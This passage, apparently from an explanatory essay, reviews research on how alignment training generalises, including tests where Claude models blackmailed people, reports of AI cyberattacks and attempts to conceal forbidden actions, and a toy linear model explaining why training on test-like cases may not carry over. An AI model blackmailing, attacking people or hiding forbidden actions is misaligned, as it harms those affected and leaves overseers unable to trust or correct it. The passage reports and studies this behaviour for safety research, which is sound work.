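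The model trained on advice misbehaved least often overall on an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour than the tests. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests without a corresponding improvement on the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

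Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem came from gaps in safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary conversations without tools. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned about AIs from pretraining text, including science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on stories of AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

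Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found more direct evidence that earlier training determines behaviour that fine-tuning does not specify. They trained models on documents about different specifications of intended behaviour, then fine-tuned them identically. The models generalised to different values depending on the specification they had read about. Linear models are similar, since fine-tuning leaves their weights unchanged in directions outside the span of the new inputs.

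Other evidence on how well alignment training generalises is mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's interpretability team now spends much of its time investigating unwanted behaviour, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and attempts to conceal forbidden actions. By contrast, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with long conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These failures already had public benchmarks, so the result may not extend to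 failures that nobody has characterised.

### Why the theorems do not settle these cases

The covariate-shift theorems keep the relation between input and output fixed and change the inputs. Some of the largest effects in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments came from changing the outputs, and no comparison of input distributions can explain those effects. The AI behaves well in both the second and third rows of the table, which differ mainly in how it explains itself. In the advice data, a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution made a similar difference. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19% instead of about 1%.

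Post-training changes which continuation is right, so the assumption that the source and target distributions share a best predictor fails too. In reinforcement learning, the source distribution changes during training because the model's actions determine which situations it encounters next.

Excess risk is also the wrong measure for rare disasters. An error of 1 on one in 10,000 target inputs adds only 0.0001 to the average squared error. A model could therefore satisfy a theorem's guarantee of low average error and still do serious harm on those inputs.

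A toy version of the linear theory can show how training on test-like cases might fail to carry over to other situations. Let the model's tendency to do harm be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures the style of the test scenarios and x₂ measures the temptation to break rules. Before fine-tuning, w = (0, 1). The test scenarios have x = (3, 1), and other tempting situations have x = (0, 1). Gradient descent on the test scenarios, with a target output of zero, ends at w = (−0.3, 0.9), so the tendency is zero in the tests but still 0.9 in the other situations. Gradient descent on the other situations ends at w = (0, 0), which removes the tendency everywhere.

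The preference for strong directions causes the failure here, because the style of the scenarios is the strongest feature in the test-like data. But the numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the corresponding features in Claude. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain why their methods work, and most of their experiments used models below the largest size. AISI similarly says that most current accounts of why language models fail outside their training distribution are explanations made after the fact, not quantitative theories that could have predicted the failure.
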